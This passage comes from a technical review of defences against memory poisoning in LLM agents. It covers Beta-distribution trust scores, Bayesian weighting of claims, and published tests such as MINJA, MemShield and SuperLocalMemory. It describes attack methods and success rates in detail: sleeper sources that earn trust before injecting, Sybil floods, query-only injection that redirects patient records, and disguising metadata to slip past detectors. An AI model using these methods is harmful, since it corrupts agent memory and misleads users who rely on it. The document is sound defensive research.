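A source's score can also adjust the threshold of a filter that reads the content. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, built a filter that estimates the probability p that a retrieved document is poisoned. If letting poison through is ρ times as bad as withholding a clean document, the filter should block when pρ > 1 − p, which is equivalent to p > 1/(1 + ρ). A factor κ from the source's Beta distribution then multiplies the odds of poison, so the threshold becomes 1/(1 + ρκ). With ρ = 10, the filter blocks a document from a neutral source (κ = 1) when p exceeds 0.09. The threshold drops to 0.03 if the source's record triples the odds of poison, and rises to 0.23 if the record cuts them to a third.

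This neatly combines the two kinds of evidence, but Kumar and Sahaym don't claim that it provides any protection. Their filter wrongly blocked 2.6% of clean documents with or without the trust factor, and an attacker who knew how the filter worked got 97.7% of poisoned documents past it. Moving the threshold often made no difference, because when the estimates of p cluster near 0 and 1, almost any threshold selects the same documents. A cost-based threshold changed no decisions in 12 of 26 test conditions.

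Ranking is gentler, at least in principle. Suppose the system ranks entries by a × similarity + b × trust. A distrusted entry overtakes a trusted one when its lead in similarity exceeds (b/a) times the gap in trust. In the system *Utility Under Attack* tested, the original weights required a lead of 0.175. The attacker's false statements gained 0.32 in similarity because their wording resembled the likely question. They made up 1.2% of the stored text and cut accuracy from 85% to 30%. The ranking was not measurably better than having no defence (p = 0.80, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 80% of the time).

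The larger weight from earlier raises the required lead to 0.54. In a store where most untrusted entries were harmless, it brought accuracy back from 32% to 70%. But when the correct answers had arrived through an untrusted channel, the system retrieved none of the evidence for any of 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. *Utility Under Attack* concludes that no weight works for this kind of sum, because attackers can raise an entry's similarity by about as much as honest entries' similarities differ. It proposes reserving space in the results instead, an idea its author hasn't yet built. A memory might give distrusted sources at most two of ten places. A false entry could still take one of them, but the model would receive it alongside any trusted entries that contradict it.

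It's probably safer for ordinary code to apply a source's score before the model reads the entry than to print the score beside the entry and let the model judge. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) varied the label, date, source and position of a stale note in all 16 combinations and measured how far models relied on the outdated value. An official-looking source made little difference at any model size, whereas removing the note's label made models of every size rely on the outdated value more. The study didn't test numerical scores, but if an official-looking source hardly changes a model's answer, a printed "0.2" may not change it much either.

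Finally, a score can control how fast an entry fades. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (Bhardwaj, 2026) multiplies the normal decay rate by 1 + κ(1 − τ), where τ is the source's trust score and κ = 2. If entries from a fully trusted source lose half their strength in 30 days, those from a source with a score of 0.5 do so in 15 days, and those from a source with a score of zero in 10. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) reports that the released version of this rule never had any effect. Even a working version would be slow, since a planted entry can do harm on the first day. The system also strengthens entries that are accessed frequently, so a false entry that the agent uses often would resist fading.

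### Scores fixed at writing and scores looked up later

SuperLocalMemory saves a trust score with each entry when it writes the entry, and that score doesn't change afterwards. A system can instead store the source's identity and look up the source's current score whenever it retrieves the entry.

The choice between stamped and live scores matters most for a sleeper source. After 100 confirmations on a Beta(1, 1) prior, the README has a score of 0.99, and a false server address saved from it is stamped 0.99. If contradictions later lower the README's score to 0.2, a system that uses the stamp still treats the address as almost certainly correct, while a system that uses live scores gives it 0.2, like every other entry from the README.

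| Entry | Stamped score | Live score | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| False entry from a sleeper, written at 0.99, source now at 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| True entry from a newcomer, written at 0.50, source now at 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| False entry from a distrusted source, written at 0.25, source now at 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

Live scores can rise as well as fall, and the bottom row shows how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker plants a false entry first, then supplies true entries on other matters until the source's rising score raises the false entry's weight. Using the lower of the two scores prevents this, but it also keeps an honest new source's early entries at 0.5 unless the agent checks them one by one.

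A live score also demotes the true entries the README supplied before anyone tampered with it. If the README is under version control, the system can treat the revisions before and after a suspicious change as separate sources, so that the earlier ones keep their score. An entry that has passed a direct check should keep that result, whatever happens to its source's score.

*From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) makes the general case for live scores, arguing that trust should be "a runtime decision, not a property of the stored item". It recommends penalising entries at retrieval according to how long ago the agent last verified them, and treating retrieved entries as hypotheses until the agent has checked them again. Stamps are still worth keeping because, after an attack, they help an investigator work out which entries arrived while the source had a good reputation.

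### Turning scores into evidence

Ranking decides which entries the model sees, but the agent may still have to choose between entries that conflict. Suppose the project uses either PostgreSQL or MySQL, and a source with reliability r reports that it uses PostgreSQL. If that is true, the source had probability r of reporting it. If the project really uses MySQL, the source had probability 1 − r of making this report. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the odds of PostgreSQL by r/(1 − r), and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

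new log-odds = old log-odds + log(r/(1 − r))

When r is the mean of a Beta(α, β) distribution, r/(1 − r) equals α/β, so a source with Beta(8, 2) multiplies the odds by 4.

This example assumes for now that all claims are independent. If the odds start even and four sources with scores of 0.9 report PostgreSQL, each report multiplies the odds by 9, giving 9⁴ = 6,561 to 1, or natural log-odds of 8.79. Other sources then report MySQL.

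| Reliability of each MySQL claim | Effect on the odds of MySQL | Change in log-odds | Claims needed to overturn PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Divides them by 4 | −1.39 | No number is enough |
| 0.50 | None | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.51 | Multiplies them by 1.04 | +0.04 | 220 |
| 0.55 | Multiplies them by 1.22 | +0.20 | 44 |
| 0.67 | Multiplies them by 2 | +0.69 | 13 |
| 0.90 | Multiplies them by 9 | +2.20 | 5 |

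A large enough number of malicious sources can always outvote the good ones if each scores above 0.5, but adding more has no effect if they score 0.5 or less. The prior therefore matters more than it seemed to when the score was only a gate. A new source under Beta(1, 1) starts at exactly 0.5, so a thousand Sybil identities with no record carry no weight. Under SuperLocalMemory's Beta(2, 1) prior, a new source starts at 0.67, and 13 new identities would be enough to outvote the four good sources. With Beta(1, 1), the attacker would first need one confirmation for each of the 13.

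A sleeper source also keeps its influence until its live score falls to 0.5. For the README with 100 confirmations, this takes 100 contradictions with plain counts, but only 14 with a forgetting factor of 0.95. If the system has kept each claim with its source, it can then revise the belief by subtracting the amount that the claim added under the old score and adding the amount for the new one. If it has kept only the final probability, it can't separate the README's contribution from the rest.

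Under the formula, a claim from a source scored below 0.5 counts as evidence against that claim. This makes sense for a source that is reliably wrong, but an attacker can exploit it by using a distrusted source to state the truth. Each true report of PostgreSQL from a source at 0.2 divides the odds of PostgreSQL by 4, so seven of them would outweigh the four good sources. Treating every score below 0.5 as 0.5 prevents this. The agent then ignores the distrusted source, so a flood of entries from it still has no effect.

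Some memory software uses an update with no break-even point at all. The code of one released library, on Docs.rs, a documentation site for the Rust programming language, updates beliefs by a rule known as Noisy-OR:

new belief = 1 − (1 − old belief) × (1 − confidence in the new evidence)

Noisy-OR never lowers a belief, so every repetition of a claim raises it, even at low confidence. A belief of 0.05 passes 0.5 after three claims at 0.2 confidence and reaches 0.90 after ten, unless it decays between them. Noisy-OR suits a conclusion that any one of several separate causes would make true, but ten repetitions of one web page are not separate causes.

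### When there are more than two possible answers

Singh's memory system, Nous, keeps a probability for every possible value of an attribute, such as the project's database. Write |V| for the number of values. Singh gives the reported value a likelihood of r and divides the remaining 1 − r equally among the others, so each of those gets (1 − r)/(|V| − 1). One report then multiplies the odds of the reported value against any single rival by

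r(|V| − 1)/(1 − r)

Setting this equal to 1 gives r = 1/|V|. The break-even point is 0.5 with two possible values, 0.2 with five and 0.1 with ten. A source that is right one time in five is informative about ten databases if its errors are spread evenly, because it still names the right one more often than any particular wrong one. This changes what a flood of claims at 0.2 can do against four claims at 0.9:

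| Possible values | Break-even reliability | Effect of one claim at 0.2 | Claims at 0.2 needed to overturn four at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | Divides the odds by 4 | No number is enough |
| 5 | 0.20 | None | No number is enough |
| 7 | 0.14 | Multiplies the odds by 1.5 | 40 |
| 10 | 0.10 | Multiplies the odds by 2.25 | 22 |

Singh reports that Nous resists any number of false claims as long as their channel's trust level is 0.5 or lower. That limit is the break-even point for an attribute with two possible values, which fits a test with one true value and one false one, but it wouldn't hold for an attribute with ten. Nous also adds each new value to its list, so an attacker could expand a list of two databases to ten by mentioning eight invented ones. Under the stated formula, later claims for the false value at a trust level of 0.2 would then raise its odds instead of lowering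 them.

The problem comes from assuming that errors are spread evenly. That may be reasonable for honest mistakes, but an attacker repeats the same false value every time. It's safer to assume that all of a source's errors could fall on the value it reports, which means using r/(1 − r) regardless of the number of possible values. The break-even point then stays at 0.5. This rule reduces the influence of honest but poor sources, which seems a minor drawback.

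### Several claims from one source

Five entries from the same README are not independent evidence, although we have so far counted each claim as independent. If the README is less reliable than its score suggests, all five entries are less reliable too.

Suppose the README has Beta(8, 2) and its five entries all report PostgreSQL. Putting the mean of 0.8 into the formula each time gives odds of 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1. To allow for the uncertainty about the README's reliability p, the agent should compare the average of p⁵ over the Beta distribution with the average of (1 − p)⁵. Each average is a product of simple steps. The first claim is right with probability 8/10. If it was right, the README's counts become (9, 2), so the second is right with probability 9/11, and so on. The same steps for five wrong claims start with 2/10 and 3/11. The denominators cancel, leaving

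odds = (8 × 9 × 10 × 11 × 12)/(2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6) = 95,040/720 = 132

Together, the five claims therefore multiply the odds by 132 instead of 1,024. Each claim has less effect than the one before, with successive factors of 4, 3, 2.5, 2.2 and 2.

The amount of evidence behind the score now matters too. Beta(4, 1) and Beta(80, 20) both have a mean of 0.8, and a single claim from either source is worth 4 to 1. But five claims are worth 56 to 1 from the newer source, Beta(4, 1), and 726 to 1 from Beta(80, 20), which has a longer record.

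Even 132 to 1 is usually too high, because the calculation still assumes that each claim in the README comes from a separate check. That is roughly true of a monitoring tool that connects to the database every morning. But a README usually states the fact once and the agent reads it five times, or an attacker pastes the same sentence into five sections, so exact copies should count only once.

| How the agent counts claims from a Beta(8, 2) source | 1 claim | 5 claims | 50 claims |
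|---|---|---|---|
| Each at the mean, as if independent | 4 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 | About 10³⁰ to 1 |
| Separate claims with a shared, uncertain reliability | 4 to 1 | 132 to 1 | About 5.2 million to 1 |
| Exact copies, counted once | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

The last column shows that allowing for a shared reliability slows the growth in the odds but doesn't stop a flood, since 50 claims still outweigh the 6,561 to 1 that four good sources provided. For most documents, the sensible default is to count one vote per source on each fact, and to count more only when the source has demonstrably made a new observation. Reworded copies should count toward the same limit, since an attacker can have a language model paraphrase a sentence as often as they like.

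### What Nous gained from weighting

In Singh's test, this kind of Bayesian updating did not improve an agent's memory. Singh used three conversations from LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long dialogues, and replaced the Bayesian update with a rule that keeps the latest value. A language-model judge marked 72.5% of the answers correct with the simple rule and 69.6% with the Bayesian update. On a stricter measure, based on shared words, the simple rule scored 36.3 and the Bayesian update 36.8.

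Singh gives two reasons. LoCoMo rarely contains conflicting claims, and Nous had given every claim the same reliability, so the update had little information to use. In a simulation with conflicting claims, the Bayesian rule scored 67 with equal reliabilities, while the latest-value rule scored 74. The Bayesian rule scored 100 when the reliabilities matched the sources' true accuracy.

In the next test, a model rated each statement's reliability from its wording, giving confident statements an average of 0.95 and hedged ones 0.23. Singh wrote 60 scenarios in which a fact changed or speakers contradicted one another, then asked for the current value.

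| Method | Confidence matches correctness | True value hedged, false value confident |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian update with reliability from wording | 100% | 0% |
| Language model that reads every statement | 90% | 17% |
| Latest value | 67% | 42% |
| Most frequent value | 46% | 50% |

The result of 100 against 67 is evidence that weighting works when the weights are right. Singh designed the scenarios behind the middle column so that confident speakers would usually be correct, so the result isn't evidence that wording supplies the right weights in practice. Singh included the last column to check that design, and the Bayesian method got everything wrong there.

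An attacker can choose to sound confident. When Singh wrote false claims in an authoritative style, along the lines of "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified", the model rated them 0.96 on average. Hence the rule, mentioned earlier, that wording can only lower a channel's trust level:

r = min(trust level of the channel, confidence of the wording)

A confident false claim from a web page with a trust level of 0.2 then gets 0.2. But under the same rule, a trusted user who hedges by writing "I think we're still on PostgreSQL" might get 0.25. If there are only two possible values, the formula would count that as evidence against PostgreSQL. Treating any score below 0.5 as 0.5 also fixes this.

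Singh tested the rule against a flood of false claims by establishing a belief with four trusted claims and then adding false ones through a channel with a trust level of 0.2. The table shows the attack success rate over 400 simulated trials for each number of false claims.

| Memory strategy | 1 false claim | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority of stored claims | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
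| Reliability from wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lower of channel trust and wording | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row contains only zeros because, with two possible values, a claim at 0.2 counts as evidence against itself, so no number of them could have succeeded. It is more informative that the attack succeeded every time once Singh gave the false claims the same trust as the true ones. This means the protection came from the trust level rather than the Bayesian arithmetic. Singh also found that the defence failed when the false claims' trust was above about 0.55, which is close to the formula's prediction. If the four trusted claims are at 0.9, 50 false ones succeed above 0.54, and adding more false claims would lower that limit towards 0.5.

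Singh repeated the attack in a small coding assistant working on one repository. A false web report that the project had "migrated to MongoDB" always fooled a version that stored and retrieved every claim, but never fooled Nous. Sending the same report through a trusted tool defeated Nous completely, unless the system traced the report back to the web. When the web supplied a true correction, Nous gave the wrong answer, while the simpler version gave the right one.

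The drop in accuracy from 100% to 54% mentioned earlier is the same effect on a larger scale. Accuracy was 88% where conflicts were sparse but only 21% where there was a lot of contradictory noise, which is where a user would most want a reliable correction.

### A learned score under an assigned ceiling

Singh assigned Nous's trust levels rather than having Nous learn them through a Beta update. The flood test therefore shows how much a correctly low score helps, but not whether confirmations and contradictions would have produced that score. The attacker in Singh's test could not raise the channel's trust score above 0.2. Under a Beta score, a sleeper could have earned a score of 0.9 by submitting true entries, and then needed only five claims that looked independent to overturn the belief.

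The two approaches can work together. The developer assigns each channel a ceiling, and the system learns a Beta score for each source beneath it:

r = min(ceiling of the channel, trust score of the source)

A sleeper on the open web then can't score above the web's ceiling, however long it behaves well, while a source with a bad record still scores below it. But the ceiling is hard to choose. At 0.5, claims from the web can never change a belief, even when they are true. At 0.6, each claim multiplies the odds by 1.5, so 22 claims from separate identities overturn four claims from trusted sources scored at 0.9.

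Limiting the channel's total contribution eases this. For example, the system could let all web sources together multiply the odds of any answer by at most 9. If memory had no other evidence on a question, web sources could still settle it with a probability of up to 90%. Against the four trusted claims, however, even a thousand web sources would leave the odds at 729 to 1 in favor of those claims. The limit would also restrain a thousand honest pages reporting a real migration, so when a channel reaches it while contradicting an established belief, the agent should check the fact directly or ask the user.

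## What tests of trust scores against poisoned memory found

Unlike Nous, SuperLocalMemory has to work out its scores from how each agent behaves, and Bhardwaj tested whether those scores separate attackers from honest agents. Researchers have also tested two defences that don't count confirmations. One scores each entry as it arrives, and the other looks for entries that seem to have been planted together.

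### Three scenarios for SuperLocalMemory

In Bhardwaj's scenarios, ten simulated agents performed 200 operations each. Every agent started with a trust score of 0.67, the mean of Beta(2, 1), and the blocking threshold was 0.3. In the first scenario all ten agents were honest. The second included one agent that wrote poisoned entries from the start. The third included a sleeper, which behaved normally for 100 operations and then injected contradictory content.

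| Scenario | Score after good behaviour | Attacker's final score |
|---|---|---|
| All agents honest | 0.945 | – |
| One constant poisoner | 0.946 (the nine honest agents) | 0.048 |
| Sleeper | 0.902 (before it turned) | 0.249 |

Both attackers finished below 0.3 and Bhardwaj reports no false positives, so the scores ranked the agents correctly. But the final scores don't show how many false entries each attacker wrote before it was blocked.

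### How much got in before the block

Bhardwaj doesn't report when each attacker's score crossed 0.3. The estimate below is a rough calculation from the final scores, not a measurement.

The simplest guess is that every operation adds 1 to one of the two counts. In that case the sleeper would have finished at 102/203, or 0.50, and the system would never have blocked it. The reported 0.249 rules this out. The numbers fit better if a good operation adds a small fraction of a confirmation and a bad one adds a larger fraction of a contradiction. Assuming that nobody contradicted the honest operations and nothing confirmed the false ones, the scores imply these counts:

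| Agent | Reported score | Implied α | Implied β | Evidence per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, after 200 operations | 0.945 | 17.2 | 1 | 0.076 confirmations |
| Sleeper, after 100 good operations | 0.902 | 9.2 | 1 | 0.072 confirmations |
| Constant poisoner, after 200 | 0.048 | 2 | 39.7 | 0.19 contradictions |
| Sleeper, after 100 bad operations | 0.249 | 9.2 | 27.8 | 0.27 contradictions |

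The first two rows agree closely, which somewhat supports the assumption. If the contradictions arrived evenly, the constant poisoner's score fell below 0.3 after about 19 operations, and the sleeper's only after about 77 poisoned operations. The sleeper could therefore write false entries for three quarters of its bad phase before its score fell that low.

The sleeper's score also fell only narrowly below the threshold. Each of its bad operations added 0.27 of negative evidence, compared with 0.19 for the constant poisoner, and Bhardwaj doesn't explain the difference. At 0.19 per operation, the sleeper would have finished at 0.31, just above the threshold. A longer honest phase would also have left its score higher, as the general formula for sleepers predicts. After 200 good operations instead of 100, the same 100 bad ones would have lowered the score only to 0.38, and blocking would have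 taken about 147 bad operations.

The test found no false positives, but it may not have included any honest mistakes. The honest agents' scores are what agents would get if nobody ever contradicted them, and under Beta(2, 1) such an agent's score can't fall below its starting value of 0.67. If nobody did contradict them, the test couldn't show whether the system would block an honest agent for making mistakes.

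### A printed rule that isn't a Beta update

The formula Bhardwaj gives for updating trust is a different one:

new score = old score + δ / (1 + 0.01n)

n is the number of signals the agent has received, and δ is the size of the new signal. Every agent starts with a trust score of 1.0. A verified recall adds 0.015, a consistent write adds 0.01, and a low error rate adds 0.02. A contradictory write subtracts 0.02, an abnormal burst of activity subtracts 0.025, and flagged content subtracts 0.03.

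This rule keeps no counts, and its score doesn't estimate the probability that the next entry is correct. An agent's score rises on average as long as fewer than a third of its writes are contradictory. Assuming the score can't exceed 1, an agent whose writes are false a quarter of the time would keep a score close to 1.0, whereas its plain Beta score would settle at 0.75.

The divisor also makes established agents harder to block, because it grows with every signal and never shrinks. A new agent's score falls below 0.3 after 42 contradictory writes. For an agent with a full score, this takes 84 contradictory writes if it has 100 earlier signals, and about 460 if it has 1,000.

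The printed rule can't have produced the test results, since an honest agent that starts at 1.0 and receives only positive signals would finish at 1.0, not 0.945. Bhardwaj states that trust in the test was the mean of a Beta distribution. The release page for version 3.3 of Bhardwaj's open-source software lists Beta-distribution scoring for each agent and each fact, but doesn't give the prior or the weights. *SuperLocalMemory V3* (2026) describes scores that change when an entry is accessed, confirmed or contradicted. If access raises an entry's score, a false entry will gain trust as the agent keeps using it.

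A developer who installs the system should therefore check in the code which rule actually runs, and then test whether the scores change, especially since *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* later reported that several of the system's learning mechanisms had no effect.

### If the system misses some contradictions

Bhardwaj generated the benchmark's memories from templates on five technical topics. Contradictions in text of that kind may be unusually easy to recognise, and Bhardwaj gives no error rate for recognising them. The reconstructed counts give some idea of how much this matters. Suppose each false entry that the system misses counts as a normal, good operation:

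| Share of the sleeper's false entries recognised | Score after 100 false entries | False entries before the block |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | 77 |
| 75% | 0.34 | About 130 |
| 50% | 0.47 | About 410 |
| 38% or less | 0.54 or more | No number is enough |

With a recognition rate of 75%, which would be respectable for paraphrased text, the sleeper would have got through the whole test unblocked. The same arithmetic applies to an attacker who mixes true and false entries, even if every false entry is recognized. If no more than 38% of the entries are false, the score never stays below 0.3 for long enough to matter, and after a good start it never falls below 0.3 at all. Bhardwaj didn't test attackers who adapt in this way.

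The test also did not measure what a model would have believed or done after reading the memory. Bhardwaj notes as a limitation that trust did not affect the ranking of search results. Until the block, an entry from an agent with a trust score of 0.31 was therefore ranked the same way as one from an agent with a score of 0.95. The test is evidence about the first of the four meanings of resistance, low scores for bad sources, but not about the next two.

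### An attack that only asks questions

The other two defences respond to an attack called MINJA. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) assumed that the attacker is an ordinary user with no direct access to the agent's memory. The agent stores past queries and its own reasoning in a memory shared by all users. When a new query comes in, it retrieves similar records as examples.

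In the medical version, the attacker asks a normal question about one patient and adds a false remark that the patient's data has moved to another patient's record. The agent reasons as if the remark were true. The attacker then repeats the question with less and less of the remark, until memory holds an ordinary-looking question paired with false reasoning. When a clinician later asks about the first patient, the agent may return the second patient's prescriptions.

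The attack worked on agents for online shopping, health records and general questions. On average, the malicious records entered memory 98.2% of the time, and the agent then produced the attacker's intended reasoning 76.8% of the time.

MINJA is hard for a source score to handle because the agent itself wrote the false reasoning. A system that attributes entries to the agent that wrote them, as SuperLocalMemory does, would count the contradiction against the hospital's own assistant. Attributing entries to the user who asked the question is better, but in MINJA's setting the agent decides whether to keep a record based on that same user's feedback. A developer who counted this feedback as confirmation would let attackers confirm their own entries.

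### What legitimate entries did to the attack

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) suspected that MINJA succeeded because the agent's memory was almost empty. They repeated the attack on a health-record agent, using one pair of patients and 50 wordings of the false remark. In some runs, they first gave the agent six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient.

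| Legitimate entries at the start | Entries retrieved per query | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six legitimate entries were enough to stop most attacks when the agent retrieved only three entries. (The 7% is rounded from 6.67%, which 50 trials can't produce, so some trials must have dropped out.) Doubling the attacker's queries from two to four made little difference on its own. Retrieving more entries made the attack succeed more often again, which is unsurprising. Six legitimate entries and four planted ones make ten, so an agent that retrieved ten was reading its entire memory unless other entries had accumulated.

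Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very hard to carry out on a real hospital system, which may hold millions of records. That seems too optimistic, because retrieval selects the entries most similar to the question, and a million records about other patients do little to crowd out a planted entry about this one. Their agent measured similarity by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into the other, which favoured entries that mentioned only the targeted patient. Other retrieval methods may not favour such entries. Still, the first two rows show that the attack success rate on an empty memory can be many times the rate on a memory with a few relevant entries. A defence tested only on the fuller memory may therefore seem to prevent attacks that the legitimate entries prevented.

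### A trust score for each entry

Sunil and colleagues built a defence that gives each memory entry a composite trust score between 0 and 1. Unlike a Beta-Binomial score, it comes from inspecting that entry rather than from the source's record, and later outcomes don't change it.

The agent's language model also acts as a guard, which first screens the query for suspicious phrases and subtler signs of manipulation. If the query passes, the agent answers it. The guard then scores the result on whether the generated code is safe and relevant to the question and whether the answer is correct. Further checks adjust the score by comparing the answer with the dataset's labels, looking for phrases that redirect one patient's identity to another's and, optionally, running the code again in isolation. Only entries with a high enough score enter memory.

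At retrieval, the system lowers each entry's trust score as the entry ages. It excludes entries whose scores fall below a threshold and ranks the rest by a combination of similarity and trust. This goes further than SuperLocalMemory, where trust had no effect on ranking.

Sunil and colleagues ran 101 poisoned queries against the defence with each of two models:

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash |
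|---|---|---|
| Entries that reached the trust check | 23 | 151 |
| Rejected | 23 | 69 |
| Highest score among rejected entries | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Accepted | 0 | 82 |
| Score of every accepted entry | – | 1.0 |
| Poisoned entries among those accepted | 0 | 54 |

With GPT-4o-mini, no entries got into memory, poisoned or otherwise. With Gemini, two thirds of the stored entries were poisoned, and all of them had a perfect trust score.

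Sunil and colleagues' results suggest that the trust scores failed to separate poisoned entries from harmless ones, which is a worse problem than the threshold calibration they describe. In the Gemini run, no entry scored between 0.40 and 1.0, so every threshold in that range would have admitted the same 54 poisoned entries and 28 harmless ones. A higher threshold would have rejected everything, and a lower one would have let in more. A threshold can separate good entries from bad only if the scores already do. Each run used one model as both agent and judge, so the model that had accepted the false remark also judged the result.

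Lowering trust scores with age couldn't fix this. Poisoned and harmless entries written on the same day with a score of 1.0 lose trust at the same rate, and in a simulated retrieval with a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed none of the 82 entries. Ageing may even help the attacker in the long run, because the old, legitimate entries that protected the agent in the earlier experiment are the first to lose trust.

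Feeding the guard's verdicts into a Beta score for each user wouldn't correct those verdicts when they are wrong for a reason the attacker controls. Suppose one user sent all 101 poisoned queries to the Gemini agent, starting from Beta(1, 1), and the system counted the 54 acceptances as confirmations and the other 47 queries as contradictions. The user's score would be 55/103, or 0.53, well above the usual blocking threshold of 0.3.

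Sunil and colleagues suggest checking any redirection an entry claims against a database that nobody can alter, before the entry becomes permanent. Outside evidence of this kind worked for BaRe-Mem and SENTINEL, and it would have been decisive here because the hospital's records show which data belongs to which patient.

### Looking for entries planted together

The defence in *MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) checks the entries retrieved for a query, usually four, for signs that one party planted several of them. The check uses only metadata on who wrote each entry, when, and in which session or context. It avoids judging sources or content where possible.

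From these it calculates three numbers between 0 and 1:

- the share of pairs of entries written within a short time of each other;
- 1 minus the number of different writers divided by the number of entries;
- the largest share of entries with the same context tag.

In one example, the question is whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich. The answer is yes in three of the four retrieved entries. One writer added all three in the same session within four seconds, and the fourth is an old encyclopedia entry. Three of the six pairs of entries are close in time, which gives 0.5. Two writers among four entries also give 0.5, and three of the four entries share a context tag, which gives 0.75. A logistic formula combines these numbers into a score of 0.91. MemShield flags the group without calling a language model because the score is above the threshold of 0.78, which was chosen so that about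 5% of clean groups exceed it.

If a group passes this first test, a language model estimates for each entry the probability that it is malicious, and MemShield takes the highest of the four. To set the limit it uses conformal calibration, which means measuring the same quantity on N clean groups and placing the limit so that a new clean group will rarely exceed it. As long as new clean groups resemble the calibration groups, the chance of a false alarm is at most

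α + 1/(N + 1)

where α is now the chosen error rate and not a Beta count. With α = 0.05 and N = 30, the bound is 0.082. A trust score with a hand-picked threshold of 0.3 offers no guarantee of this kind.

The tests covered every combination of four language models, three retrieval systems and four datasets, with 30 clean and 60 poisoned groups in each.

| Model | Poisoned groups caught, model's judgement alone | Metadata alone | MemShield | Clean groups flagged by MemShield |
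|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 31% | 99% | 99% | 12.2% |
| Llama-8B | 64% | 99% | 99% | 10.6% |
| Qwen-7B | 56% | 99% | 99% | 9.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 99% | 99% | 6.4% |

Mistral rated nearly everything as malicious, so calibration set its limit to the maximum and its judgement could flag nothing. The bottom row therefore shows the metadata test alone, which flagged 6.4% of clean groups. The other three models' judgements added 3 to 6 percentage points of false alarms and almost no detections.

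In their workshop abstract, Deshmukh and Das report that the results fall within the bound of 0.082, but the slides show an average false-alarm rate of 0.096. The bound covers only the language model's false alarms, and a clean group can also fail the metadata test. Adding that test's nominal rate of 0.05 gives a combined limit of about 0.13, and all four models are below it.

The advertised saving of 67.8% in model calls has a similar problem, because two thirds of the test groups were poisoned. The metadata test flagged nearly all of those without calling the model, which accounts for almost all of the reported saving. In ordinary use, nearly every group is clean, passes the metadata test and goes on to the model, so the saving would be closer to 6%.

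### Attackers who hide the pattern

Deshmukh and colleagues also tested attackers who knew what MemShield looks for, which neither Bhardwaj nor Sunil and colleagues did.

| What the attacker did | Poisoned groups caught |
|---|---|
| Nothing special | 99% |
| Spread the writing times | 87% |
| Used different writer names | 73% |
| Disguised writers, times and contexts together | 47% |

These figures are respectable against an attacker who defeats only one signal. But an attacker with a few Sybil identities and a week can defeat all three, and then more than half of the attacks get through. This is worse than planting a single entry, which MemShield doesn't try to detect, although Deshmukh and colleagues describe the two as equivalent. Four entries planted under four names on four days can still fill all four places in the prompt, so that every entry the agent sees agrees with the others.

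The defence also depends on having many writers. If a coding assistant saves four notes about a database migration during one ten-minute session, they all have the same writer, time and context. The three numbers are 1, 0.75 and 1, each higher than in the example of the poisoned sandwich entries. Calibrating on the assistant's own clean notes would raise the threshold and prevent most of these false alarms, but the sandwich attack would then also go undetected.

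MemShield's one clear advantage over a Beta score is that it needs no track record. It can flag three new identities the first time their entries appear together, whereas a Beta score can't flag them until somebody contradicts them. But MemShield can't detect a single false server address planted through a well-established README. A Beta score could register the contradiction if the agent checked the address.

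### Measured against the four meanings

| Meaning of resistance | SuperLocalMemory | Sunil and colleagues' entry scores | MemShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sources end up with low scores | Yes in simulation, but slowly for the sleeper | It doesn't score sources, and 54 poisoned entries scored 1.0 | It doesn't score sources |
| The agent does not come to hold false beliefs | Not measured | Storage only: no poisoned entries with one model, 54 with the other | Detection only: 99% of planted groups caught, 47% when disguised |
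| The agent takes no harmful action | Not measured | Not reported with the defence switched on | Not reported |
| Honest sources keep their influence | Yes, though perhaps no honest agent was ever contradicted | No with one model, partly with the other | About 10% of clean groups flagged |

None of the three reported the rate that matters to a user, which is how often attacks succeed when the defence is running and the planted entry can influence a later task. *MemPoison* (2026) did compare several families of defence by how agents behaved afterwards, and found that none was sufficient on its own. Checks on what enters memory, the main focus of SuperLocalMemory and of Sunil and colleagues, worked mainly against entries that were harmful by themselves, and much less against entries that do harm only in combination or when a particular trigger appears.

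When attacks are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than detections. If one retrieved group in a thousand is poisoned, MemShield's average rates imply about 97 false alarms for every attack it catches. An agent that discarded every flagged group would lose a tenth of the unpoisoned groups it retrieved.

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured such side effects by running four memory defences on conversations that contained no attack. The tests used 750 turns of dialogue and 255 questions, repeated three times. A language model that screened each turn before storage blocked 0.4% of turns. A second defence asked the model, at every retrieval, whether each memory seemed trustworthy. It dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged, but because it judged ten per question, 14.9% of questions lost at least one. A blind audit of 50 dropped memories found good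 reason to drop only two.

Neither defence measurably reduced the accuracy of the agent's answers. The retrieval check changed it by +0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to +3.8, so a loss of two points can't be ruled out. An earlier version of the study reported a loss of 4.4 points. Bhowmik traced 2.9 of those points to an accidental difference in the language model between the runs with and without the defence. This mistake is easy to make when adding a trust score to an existing agent.

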